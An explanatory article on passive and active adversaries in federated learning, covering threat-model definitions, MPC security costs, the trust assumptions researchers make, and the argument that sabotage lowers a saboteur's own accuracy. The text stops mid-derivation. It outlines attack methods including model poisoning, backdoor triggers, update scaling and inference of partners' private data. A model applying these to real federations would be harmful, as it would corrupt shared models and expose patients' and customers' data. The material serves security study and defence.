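# Passive and active adversaries in collaborative and federated learning

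## What do "passive" and "active" mean when several parties train a model together?

In collaborative learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together without pooling their raw data. Hospitals are the usual example, because each may hold too few records to train a good model of, say, patient survival, and confidentiality rules keep them from merging their files. In federated learning, the best-known form, each party (called a client) trains on its own data and sends the results to a central server, which combines them into a shared global model. By 2019 Google was using federated learning for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for parts of iOS, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

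Even when all parties keep their raw data local, one of them can try to infer private facts from what the others send, or try to spoil the shared model. Any claim that a scheme is secure therefore depends on a threat model, a description of what a dishonest party may do. The basic distinction is between a passive adversary, who follows the protocol and tries to infer private data from what it sees, and an active adversary, who may deviate from the protocol. Many analyses consider only passive adversaries, and a common defence of that choice is that a saboteur would damage a model it means to use itself. Whether that defence holds depends on how the terms are defined, and cryptographers and machine-learning researchers distinguish passive from active differently.

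### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016, along with federated averaging, the algorithm that most later work builds on. Training runs in rounds. At the start of each one, the server picks some clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends them the current global model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results into a new global model. Avent and colleagues put a typical phone application at 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. They call such federations cross-device. A cross-silo federation joins organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them.

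On the client's side, training means repeating one small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(b;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $b$ for a small batch of the client's data, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on that batch. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client moves the weights the other way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets. After many such steps client $k$ holds its own version of the model, $\theta_t^k$. The server then takes a weighted average, which Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, write as

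$$\theta_t = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_t^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of records client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over all the clients taking part. Since the fractions add up to one, the same rule also reads

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_t^k, \qquad \Delta_t^k = \theta_t^k - \theta_{t-1}$$

The difference $\Delta_t^k$ is the client's update. Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, so the server multiplies their updates by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates to one model weight are +2, +1 and −1, the server changes that weight by 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1.

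The server never sees the data, so in this basic scheme it cannot verify the updates or the record counts used to weight them. The formula does not limit the size of either. If the smallest hospital multiplies its update by ten, it shifts the global model as far as if all three hospitals had sent the original update.

A client can also work out the combined update of all the other clients by keeping the global model from two successive rounds, subtracting one from the other, and removing its own contribution. With only two participants, the result is the other party's update multiplied by a known factor.

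### Training without a server, without shared features, or without visible data

Peer-to-peer learning has no server. Each client takes a training step and then averages its weights with those of a few neighbours. No single global model exists during training, though a well-designed scheme gradually brings the local models into agreement. A curious participant receives its neighbours' weights directly.

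Federated averaging as described above is horizontal, meaning that every client holds the same kinds of facts about different people. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank and a fund company that each know part of a customer's finances. The two companies first match their customer lists, then train a model together by exchanging intermediate results. In the paper's setting, only one party holds the labels, which are the answers the model learns to predict, such as whether a customer repaid a loan.

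A third approach, secure multiparty computation (MPC), hides the calculation. MPC is a family of cryptographic protocols that let $n$ parties compute a function of their private inputs. *UTrace* (2024) gives the standard definition, under which the protocols reveal nothing beyond what the output implies. When the function is a training run, the output is the finished model. Data owners commonly split every number into random-looking shares and hand these to several computing parties, none of which can learn anything from its own shares. MPC requires heavy communication, and protocols that guard only against passive adversaries have less overhead than those that guard against active ones.

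### Three adversaries from cryptography

MPC is also where the vocabulary comes from. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describes a semi-honest party as one that follows the protocol properly but keeps a record of all its intermediate computations. "Honest-but-curious" and "passive" are other names for the same thing. He also makes precise what it means for such a party to learn nothing it should not. Suppose one party holds $x$, the other holds $y$, and the first should receive $f_1(x,y)$. Its view of the protocol consists of its input, its random coin tosses and every message that reaches it. For a function without randomness of its own, the protocol is private if an efficient program $S$ exists such that

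$$S\big(x,\, f_1(x,y)\big) \approx \text{view}_1(x,y)$$

and likewise for the other party. The sign $\approx$ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. If the party could have produced a convincing transcript by itself, from nothing more than its own input and output, then the real transcript taught it nothing further.

A malicious or active party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false messages, computing something else, or stopping halfway. To define security against such a party, cryptographers compare the real protocol with an imaginary one in which everyone gives their inputs to an incorruptible third party, which computes and returns the results. A protocol is secure if an adversary can achieve no more in the real version than in the imaginary one.

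Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added an adversary between these two. A covert adversary is willing to cheat only if the risk of exposure is low enough. Their definition includes a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability $p$, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, a strategy that would always succeed must be detected at least half the time. The definition is useful only when a protocol can achieve that detection rate and exposure would harm the cheater.

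A proof of security against passive adversaries does not cover the other two kinds. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes simple attacks that let an active party in a passively secure protocol reconstruct exact training data.

### What machine-learning researchers call an attack

Machine-learning papers usually distinguish the two by what the attacker changes. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a software benchmark for attacks and defences, defines an active adversary as one that manipulates training data or models for a malicious purpose, and a passive adversary as one that changes neither and only makes inferences.

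A passive adversary can be a server that studies the updates it collects, a client that studies the successive global models, or an eavesdropper on the network who studies both. An active adversary can be a client that alters its model or submits a made-up one without doing any training (a free rider), or an outsider who alters models in transit. Han and colleagues add a "sybil" that controls several clients and knows the whole system. They do not list the server by name among active adversaries, but a server that sends its clients an altered model is clearly one too.

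The attacks themselves have names that recur throughout the literature:

- **Data poisoning** changes the training data. In label flipping, for instance, the attacker relabels every example of one class as another.
- **Model poisoning** changes the update. The attacker need not have trained on anything.
- **Untargeted poisoning**, which *UTrace* calls indiscriminate, aims to lower the model's accuracy in general.
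- A **backdoor** makes the model misclassify inputs that carry a chosen feature, the trigger, while it behaves normally on everything else. A skin-cancer classifier might call any lesion harmless if a small blue sticker appears in the photograph.

Data poisoning and model poisoning describe an attack's route, while the other two terms describe its aim, so an attacker can plant a backdoor through either the data or the update. A narrower kind of targeted attack forces particular predictions on a few inputs picked in advance. Researchers generally judge targeted attacks by main-task accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The meaning of "poisoning" on its own varies. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of colluding attackers, defines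 it as degrading the model's performance but also uses it for backdoors. A claim about how "poisoning" affects accuracy may therefore be true of only one of these kinds of attack.

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers arbitrary faults, deliberate or accidental. Han and colleagues simulate three simple cases: a model whose weights are all zero, one with random weights, and one that pushes the global model backwards. If $w_g$ is the global model and $w_\ell$ the client's honestly trained one, the client in the third case submits

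$$w_g + (w_g - w_\ell)$$

In the notation used above, it sends $-\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. Melis and colleagues showed that a participant can do this by looking at which parts of the model changed. Models that process words or places first convert each one into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers only for items in the current batch, so the changes reveal which places another participant's batch contained. In a two-party experiment on location check-ins, Melis and colleagues tested whether specific location profiles had been in the other party's data. With batches of 100 records, the attack missed none of them, and 99% of its positive answers were right. With batches of 2,000, 62% of its positive answers were right. This attacker is passive under any definition because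 it trains exactly as the protocol prescribes.

### Where the two vocabularies part

Melis and colleagues also built an attack that is harder to classify. The attacker wants to know whether the other party's photographs have some property, such as showing people with glasses, that is unrelated to the model's purpose. It labels its own data for that property $p$ as well as for the official task $y$, and trains on a mixture of the two losses:

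$$L_{\text{mt}} = \alpha\, L(x,y;\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(x,p;\theta)$$

The updates from this training make the shared model represent photographs with the property differently from those without it. The victim's updates on the two kinds of photograph then differ enough for the attacker to tell them apart. Melis and colleagues call this adversary active. They also call it honest-but-curious in the cryptographic sense, because it sends no malformed messages and that definition restricts a party's messages but not its inputs.

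Both labels are defensible, so *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) splits each word in two. An *ML-passive* adversary observes the legitimate updates without changing the training procedure. An *ML-active* adversary influences the model during training so that it leaks more, for instance by feeding it specially crafted examples. A *crypto-passive* adversary follows the protocol, and a *crypto-active* one may deviate from it in any way. A client that runs the prescribed code on invented data is therefore ML-active and crypto-passive, so readers cannot assume that participants' data are genuine when a protocol is described as "secure against semi-honest participants".

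Cryptographers do not entirely agree on whether a semi-honest party may change its input. In Goldreich's semi-honest model it may not, because the party is assumed to follow its instructions. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) points out the strange result that, under this strict version, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties yet insecure against semi-honest ones.

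For example, suppose Alice holds a bit $x$, Bob holds a bit $y$, and only Bob should learn whether at least one of them is 1. Alice sends him $x$. A malicious Bob gains nothing from this that he couldn't also get from a trusted third party, because he could tell the third party that his bit is 0, and the answer would then be $x$. A semi-honest Bob isn't allowed to lie about his bit. If it is 1, the third party's answer would be 1 whatever Alice holds, so he would learn $x$ only from Alice's message. Hazay and Lindell fix this by letting the semi-honest adversary change its input, which brings the definition into line with how Melis, Mazzone and their colleagues use the term.

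Even then, it is ambiguous what counts as the input. If the protocol prescribes the local training as well as the messages, the input is the data, and a client that tampers with its update is deviating. If the protocol covers only the combining of updates, the update is itself the input, and a client can send any well-formed list of numbers without deviating. The mixed-loss attack of Melis and colleagues counts as honest-but-curious only under the second reading. The table marks where the choice of reading matters.

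| Behaviour | Machine-learning sense | Cryptographic sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the updates or models one receives | Passive | Passive |
| Running the prescribed training on invented data | Active | Passive, except in Goldreich's strict model |
| Multiplying one's own update by a constant | Active | Active if the protocol prescribes the training; passive if the update is the input |
| Adding noise to one's own update | Active if the aim is harm | Active if the protocol prescribes the training without noise; passive if the update is the input |
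| Sending nothing | Neither | Active |
| As the server, altering the model sent to clients | Active | Active |

Clients that add noise to their updates or send nothing are hard to classify under the machine-learning scheme. A hospital may add noise to its update to protect its own patients. Han and colleagues would presumably not count it as an adversary, because their definition includes malicious goals. The cryptographic definition does not depend on motive, so the hospital has deviated if the protocol prescribes an exact update. A client that sends nothing alters no data and infers nothing, but cryptographers treat a refusal to continue as malicious behaviour. In a federation of phones, such a refusal would be hard to distinguish from a flat battery, since Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out.

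### No protocol can make a party tell the truth about its data

Using protocols secure against malicious parties would not solve the whole problem. Goldreich's account of the malicious model lists three things that no protocol can prevent: a party may refuse to take part, enter with an input other than its real one, or abort early. Substituting an input would work even with the imaginary trusted third party, who computes on whatever arrives. A hospital that marks healthy scans as tumours can therefore take part in a maliciously secure training run, follow every instruction, and receive a model correctly computed from false data.

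Goldreich notes an exception. If the other parties can verify an input, a participant must either supply the correct one or stay out. Test results, for example, could be verified if the laboratory digitally signed each one. It would be much harder to verify the text people type on their phones.

Work on private training often leaves false inputs out of scope. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), for example, excludes attacks in which data owners forge their inputs to make the protocol reveal private information, and assumes that the owners supply well-formed data. It describes this as the practice of related work. The exclusion is reasonable in a paper about cryptography, provided readers do not take "secure against malicious parties" to mean "safe from poisoning". Limiting the harm from false inputs requires other tools,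 such as robust aggregation, which reduces the influence of unusual updates.

### "Active party" in vertical federated learning

In a third usage, the terms describe what data a party holds. Papers on vertical federated learning often call the party that holds the labels the "active party" and the parties that hold only features "passive parties". Neither term implies anything about whether a party is honest.

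Hu and colleagues avoid the clash by writing "label party" and "non-label party", and their results show why it is worth avoiding. They study logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of features. In each round the label party receives a gradient that is a weighted sum of its own customers' feature vectors, and it knows the vectors but not the weights in this sum. If the batch has no more customers than the label party has features, the equations almost surely have a single solution, so the label party can solve for the weights. It then subtracts everything it already knows from them, which leaves the other party's contribution to the prediction for each customer. When the other party holds just one feature, the label party can also recover that feature.

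None of this requires departing from the protocol, so the "active party" is a passive adversary here. The non-label party can also attack a version of the protocol that runs on encrypted numbers. By inserting extra ciphertexts that it created, the non-label party can recover the labels from larger batches than passive observation would allow, which makes the "passive party" an active adversary.

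## Why do so many threat models assume participants who follow the protocol?

By 2019 the passive assumption was already a convention. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) says that horizontal systems typically assume honest participants and an honest-but-curious server, so that only the server threatens anyone's privacy. For vertical systems, it says the usual assumption is honest-but-curious participants. *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Tree-based Model Learning* (Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 103 papers on training decision trees jointly. Most of those that used cryptography assumed semi-honest parties, and only a limited number tried to resist malicious ones.

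Some recent papers still assume that participants follow the protocol. *DisAgg* (2026) presents a protocol for secure aggregation, in which the server learns the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. It assumes an honest-but-curious server, "following previous works", the earliest of which dates from 2017. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) assumes, "in the first version", a curious server and curious clients who do not collude. Using the same assumption as earlier work lets researchers compare protocols on equal terms, but it is not evidence that participants follow the protocol.

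Authors also give better reasons than precedent for this assumption. Two of them explain why a researcher might study passive adversaries: cryptographic protection against active ones has a high overhead, and privacy is a hard enough problem by itself. The others are predictions that participants will not deviate, because they would be punished, would learn nothing more, or would spoil a model they want. A hospital deciding whether to join a federation needs these predictions to be true, because the first two reasons have no bearing on whether its partners will follow the protocol.

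### The price of active security

Jagielski and colleagues cite eleven papers and six software frameworks for machine learning under MPC that consider only passive adversaries, and they attribute this to the overhead of defending against active ones. *LRD-MPC* (2026), which uses MPC to run trained models rather than to train them, gives the same reason for focusing on semi-honest parties.

The extra work comes from checking the computation. Suppose several servers hold random-looking shares of two numbers and multiply them. Under nearly all passive protocols, a dishonest server can change the result from $xy$ to $xy + \varepsilon$ for an error $\varepsilon$ of its choice. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a message authentication code. Each number gets a tag that depends on a secret key, and the servers hold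 only shares of the tag. In a simple version, the tag of $x$ is $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is the key. A server that adds $\varepsilon$ to the number must also add $\alpha\varepsilon$ to the tag to avoid detection, but it does not know $\alpha$. The servers update the tags with every operation, check them before revealing a result, and abort if a tag does not match.

How much time and traffic it adds to protect against active adversaries, rather than only passive ones, depends heavily on the setting. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò and colleagues, 2026), three servers averaged the updates of two clients for a traffic-sign classifier with about 1.7 million weights. When at most one server could be corrupt, the passive protocol took 1,149 seconds and the active one took 1,522, about a third more. When two of the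 three could be corrupt, the passive protocol took 1,370 seconds and the active one took 6,234, and preparation traffic rose from 31 to 286 gigabytes.

However, those figures understate how much slower active security is. In all four runs, the servers first prepared random masks for the clients' inputs. Yuca and colleagues also built a shortcut in which clients create their own shares, which cut the faster passive protocol's time from 1,149 seconds to 20.5. They built it only for passive protocols, since the active ones must also authenticate each input. Active security with one corrupt server took 74 times as long as the shortcut. With ten clients, the shortcut took 76 seconds and the active protocol took 5,804. The servers can do much of the active protocol's work in advance, for instance while the cars are parked.

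Filienko and colleagues found a similar gap when training a generator of artificial records on gene-activity data from cancer patients. With three servers, at most one of them corrupt, training on the largest dataset took 427 seconds under the passive protocol and 20,792 seconds, nearly six hours, under the active one. Across all their datasets and sizes, the active protocol took 37 to 70 times as long. Classifiers trained on the artificial records were about 95% accurate under either protocol. The servers ran on a single machine, so a real network would add delay. Filienko and colleagues estimate that a full set of more than 20,000 genes would take about six days, which they still consider tolerable for a one-time computation.

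*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) provides a third measurement, this time for checking a trained network rather than training one. With general-purpose two-party software, moving from passive to active security raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. A passive protocol designed for the task needed 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes, but no one had built an equally specialised active version. Part of the overhead of active security may therefore exist because researchers have put more work into passive protocols.

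### Privacy first, integrity later

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) justifies assuming semi-honest clients on the grounds that even a protocol malicious clients cannot break will not protect a model if the underlying calculation is easy to manipulate. In the paper, clients encrypt their updates so that the server can average them without reading them, but a single Byzantine client can still manipulate the average and keep the model from converging.

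If nine of ten clients send +1 for some weight and the tenth sends −109, the average is −10, and even a protocol secure against malicious parties would output −10. The median would be +1, but Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it unclear whether robust rules like the median are compatible with existing secure aggregation, which researchers have mostly designed for sums. So they keep the average, assume that clients behave, and concentrate on hiding the updates. They prove only input privacy, meaning that the calculation reveals nothing beyond the finished average, and set aside output privacy, which concerns what that average itself reveals.

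A related argument is that passive security can be a stage in development. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, build their protocols from standard MPC operations such as multiplication and comparison. Anyone who needs active security can replace those operations with actively secure versions without changing the rest of the design. Filienko and colleagues made this replacement to get their two sets of timings. It protects against dishonest servers but not against clients that submit false inputs.

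Privacy and integrity also interfere with each other. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) hide hospitals' updates with random masks. Two hospitals agree on a secret number, one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, and the masks cancel in the sum. In the example above, a server that could read the updates would notice the −109 at once. With masks, it sees only a total of −100 and cannot tell who caused it. *CQSA* (2026) notes more generally that secure aggregation limits a server's ability to detect Byzantine clients. A paper that improves privacy and leaves poisoning out of scope may therefore make poisoning harder to stop. Rajabi and Toorani state openly that they claim no protection against malicious clients, poisoning or backdoors.

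### Contracts, law and reputation

Jin and colleagues at Visa Research assume the three servers are passive because different organisations run them, and "the reputational and legal cost of active deviation outweighs potential gains". They assume the clients are semi-honest too, without giving a separate reason, although the same reasoning would presumably cover a bank or a card company.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol because hospitals that collaborate know one another, can sign agreements before training starts, and work under legal safeguards. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts cross-silo learning, which tends to be a contracted collaboration between large corporations, with cross-device learning, where clients such as phones are likely to be crowd-sourced and may be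 malicious.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be virtuous. If a participant would gain $G$ by deviating, would lose $L$ if exposed, and faces exposure with probability $p$, then deviation does not pay as long as

$$pL > G$$

For a well-known company $L$ can be very large, so even a modest $p$ would be enough. The same reasoning underlies the covert adversary of Aumann and Lindell. Researchers who trust participants not to cheat still guard against curiosity because a party that only studies the messages it receives leaves no trace in the protocol, so its $p$ is close to zero.

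The case for this assumption then depends on whether active cheating is easier to notice than passive snooping. Jagielski and colleagues dispute that it is for MPC training, as a later section discusses. Rachuri co-wrote both that paper and Jin's, so a researcher can evidently adopt the assumption for one design without accepting it in general.

### The claim that deviation reveals nothing extra

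*PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) argues that a client who breaks the protocol learns no more about other clients' data than one who follows it, because its submissions change the global model but not the mechanism that protects that data.

In their design that is a strong argument. Each client limits how much any one record can affect its update, splits the update into two random-looking shares, and sends one to each of two servers. The servers add up the updates and include random noise. The aim is differential privacy, a guarantee that the output would look much the same without any given record. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs of the training procedure $M$,

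$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong privacy. A malicious client can send whatever it likes, but a victim's record still shifts the sum by no more than the fixed limit, and the servers still add their noise.

The argument does not apply to plain federated averaging, where no one limits the effect of each record or adds noise. There, a client that influences the global model also influences the updates that other clients compute from it, as in the mixed-loss attack of Melis and colleagues.

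### A shared interest in a good model

Yang and colleagues describe vertical federated learning as a "common wealth" strategy in which all parties have the same status. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues likewise list shared interests among the reasons hospitals stay honest. Organisations join a federation because none of them has enough data alone, so a participant that ruins the model wastes its own effort. The next section discusses the more specific claim that a saboteur lowers the accuracy of a model it uses itself.

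A shared interest in the model does not protect privacy. A bank may want an accurate credit model and also want to know what its partner's customers earn. Participants also don't all want the same thing from the model. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an arrangement in which a bank uses the predictions and pays the companies that supply extra features. Those companies want to be paid, and their payment depends on the model's quality only if the contract says so.

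### Malicious clients and curious servers

Many papers assume that some participants are more trustworthy than others. Gu and colleagues use separate threat models for privacy and poisoning. In the privacy model, both servers follow the protocol and do not collude with each other, though an attacker may corrupt one of them along with every client except the victim. In the poisoning model, the attacker fully controls some clients, including their data and submissions, but no server.

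One reason for the split is that the server receives material from every client and so has the best opportunity to spy without breaking any rule, while clients have the best opportunity to lie because no one else can inspect the data they supply. Another is that a federation may have thousands of anonymous clients but only one server, run by a well-known company.

There is also a technical reason, which is that someone has to check the clients. In *PRECAD*, two servers jointly verify that each update stays within a size limit, without seeing the update. If both servers were dishonest, they could accept any update. *PRoVeFL* (2026) makes much weaker assumptions. It allows for any subset of clients to be malicious and for servers that may drop updates or send out false models, but it still needs at least one honest server.

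Current papers distribute trust in almost every possible way:

| Work | Clients | Server or servers |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, horizontal learning, 2019 | Honest | Honest-but-curious |
| Gu and colleagues, poisoning analysis, 2021 | Some malicious | Follow the protocol |
| Bi and colleagues, 2024 | Some malicious | Trusted |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | Semi-honest | Semi-honest, at most one of three corrupt |
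| Yuca and colleagues, 2026 | Semi-honest | Semi-honest or malicious |
| Rajabi and Toorani, 2026 | Malicious clients out of scope | Semi-honest or malicious |
| *PRoVeFL*, 2026 | Any subset malicious | At least one honest |

Each threat model depends on what the study aims to protect. Bi and colleagues study poisoning and set privacy attacks aside because they consider it impractical to compromise the server or intercept its traffic. Yuca and colleagues study privacy and leave malicious clients to future work, so a federation that adopted both sets of assumptions would trust the server and every client.

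### Attack papers and defence papers

Assuming a semi-honest (passive) adversary strengthens an attack paper's result but limits a defence paper's. An active adversary can do everything a passive one can, because it is free to follow the protocol. An attack paper needs to find only one strategy that works, and if a passive adversary can use it, so can every stronger one. A defence must defeat every strategy, and a proof that covers only passive adversaries does not cover the other strategies open to an active one.

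The attack by Luo and colleagues shows how far a passive result can reach. A bank and a financial technology company jointly run a logistic regression model on credit-card applicants. The bank knows the model's weights, its own features $x_b$ and the prediction $v$, and wants the company's features $x_c$. Since

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = \theta_b \cdot x_b + \theta_c \cdot x_c$$

In logistic regression, the log-odds of the prediction equal the weighted sum of the features, plus a constant term if the model has one. If the bank knows the prediction, the weights and any constant, it can solve for a single unknown feature exactly. For example, a prediction of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. If the model has no constant, the bank's own features contribute 0.89 and the company's feature has weight 0.5, then that feature equals 1. Luo and colleagues assume that a secure protocol reveals nothing except the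 prediction, and the attack still works. An actively secure protocol would not prevent it, because the bank infers the feature from the protocol's correct output.

A passive attack still depends on what the adversary can see. In *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reconstruct images of microchips from one client's intercepted update, well enough to tell which layer of the chip the images show. Their attacker follows the protocol strictly, so a malicious attacker could do the same in that system. Secure aggregation would prevent both attackers from seeing the individual update.

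A passive adversary cannot use attacks that require deviating from the protocol. In *No More Guessing* (2026), the server alters the model it sends out, and the clients train on it without checking. This is not evidence that a server that sends the correct model could extract the same data. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that an earlier membership inference attack, which relies on poisoned data, is hard to apply when the adversary only observes.

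*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) protects clients by adding noise to selected layers of their models. It assumes a fully trusted server and some curious clients who try to reconstruct other people's data, and it excludes malicious servers. Each client decides how much noise a layer needs partly by comparing its own model with the global one. A malicious server chooses what global model to send, so it might be able to influence that decision. Tests against curious clients cannot show whether the server would gain anything by doing so.

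### Organisations and phones

The reasons for a passive assumption do not apply equally to a handful of hospitals and to a million phones.

| Reason | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Active security costs too much | Weaker, because organisations have powerful machines that stay online | Stronger, because phones have limited resources and often disconnect |
| Privacy deserves separate study | Reasonable | Reasonable, but leaves out a likelier threat |
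| Contracts, law and reputation | Apply to clients and servers | Apply mainly to the company running the server |
| Deviation reveals nothing extra | Depends on the protocol | Depends on the protocol |
| Everyone wants a good model | Plausible if each participant will use it | Weaker, because each phone contributes and gains little |

Crowd-sourced clients are not necessarily all hostile. Bi and colleagues treat it as realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data of up to 5% of clients, or to control the updates of up to 1%. But no contract binds the other clients, and the operator of a phone keyboard cannot sue a user it cannot identify. The assumption that participants will follow the protocol is most plausible among hospitals, which often have the resources to protect themselves without relying on it. For phones, the best reason to assume passive clients is that defending against active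 ones takes more resources, but this does not make the clients more likely to follow the protocol.

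## What is the argument that sabotage lowers the attacker's own accuracy?

The own-accuracy argument turns the participants' shared interest in a good model into a prediction about how they will behave:

1. A participant wants an accurate model.
2. It will use the global model, the same one that everyone else receives.
3. Sabotage makes the global model less accurate.
4. Therefore a participant that acts in its own interest will not sabotage training.

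The argument is attractive because nobody has to catch the saboteur. Contracts and reputation deter a cheat only through the loss $L$ that follows exposure, which has probability $p$, but a worse model harms the cheat whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose sabotage lowers a participant's accuracy on its own inputs by $c$, and the participant values each unit of accuracy at $w$. Sabotage then pays only if

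$$G > wc + pL$$

where $G$ is whatever else the participant gains by deviating. If it gains nothing else, even a small loss of accuracy is enough to make honesty the better choice, including when detection is impossible.

The argument also covers false data, which cryptography cannot prevent. Because of this limit, Vaidya (2004), in *Privacy Preserving Data Mining over Vertically Partitioned Data*, recommended combining cryptography with incentive compatibility, an idea from economics. He called a protocol incentive compatible if a cheating party either gets caught or suffers an economic loss. The own-accuracy argument is in effect a claim that joint training is already incentive compatible, without fines or payments.

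### Who makes the argument, and about whom

The argument is rarely stated explicitly in print when it concerns clients. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017) do so in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*. In their vertical system, two organisations, A and B, train a logistic regression model on encrypted numbers, while a coordinator, C, keeps the decryption key. Hardy and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the participants as honest-but-curious because A and B "have an incentive to compute an accurate model".

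That incentive supports only part of what they assume. Their definition of honest-but-curious also rules out collusion, but C could give A the key without making the model less accurate, and A could then decrypt any encrypted values it had received from B. Only one of the two organisations knows the outcome that the model predicts, and the other may have no use for the predictions, as with the paid data suppliers that Luo and colleagues describe.

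More often, authors apply the argument to whoever runs or commissions the training. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) assumes an honest server because a rational model manager has "no interest in perturbing or damaging the resulting model". The same survey allows for malicious clients, although they also receive the global model. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) trusts the server because a service provider wants its clients to have a useful model. The attacker in that paper works through clients it has taken over.

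*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why the argument might apply to one party and not another. In its blockchain-based scheme, a "requester", such as a medical institution that needs a diagnostic model, pays workers to train on their own data and validators to check the results. The paper describes all three as self-interested and rational, but says only of requesters that they "have no incentive to deviate". Workers and validators earn cryptocurrency, so they might poison the model or copy someone else's work to collect a reward.

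*SettleFL* (2026), another blockchain scheme, makes a similar division in its formulas. The payoff of the aggregator, which combines the updates, includes a reward for obtaining the desired final model. A cheating participant's payoff is its payment minus a penalty and a transaction fee, with no term for the model. A rational participant is therefore not necessarily honest. *SMTFL* (2025) assumes that all clients are rational and will not collude without some benefit, but still expects some of them to poison the model.

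Other papers that trust their clients give different reasons, or none. *Privet* (2023), a system for vertical federated learning, considers semi-honest organisations realistic because privacy regulations strictly govern their behaviour. But such regulations mainly concern how personal data is handled, and a participant could send a useless update without breaking them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) considers model poisoning between organisations impractical because several partners would have to risk breaching their contracts together, or one would have to hack others and risk prosecution.

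*FedPoP* (2025) lets clients prove that they took part in training. It allows for some malicious clients who falsely claim to have taken part, but assumes that no client poisons the model. The own-accuracy argument could explain this combination, since a client can benefit from a false claim but not from a bad model, though the threat model simply puts poisoning out of scope.

Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, state the core of the argument about clients, but as a criticism of earlier research on attacks. They write that in existing strategies, "attackers also degrade their own private models, gaining no advantage". They expect a self-interested attacker to look for a way to spoil everyone else's model and keep a good one, so they don't conclude that clients are trustworthy.

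### A worked case with ten hospitals

It is easiest to calculate how much a saboteur lowers its own accuracy when the "model" is a single average. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses a general version of this case.

Suppose $N$ hospitals want to know $\mu$, the average number of days patients take to recover from an operation. Hospital $i$ calculates an estimate $\bar{x}_i$ from its own records. Each estimate is correct on average and has an expected squared error of $v$, and the hospitals' errors are independent. If every hospital reports its estimate honestly, the server's average of them has an expected squared error of $v/N$, because independent errors partly cancel.

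Now one hospital adds a random perturbation $d$ to its estimate. The perturbation is zero on average and independent of the data. The shared result $\theta$ is then off by

$$\theta - \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar{x}_i - \mu) + \frac{d}{N}$$

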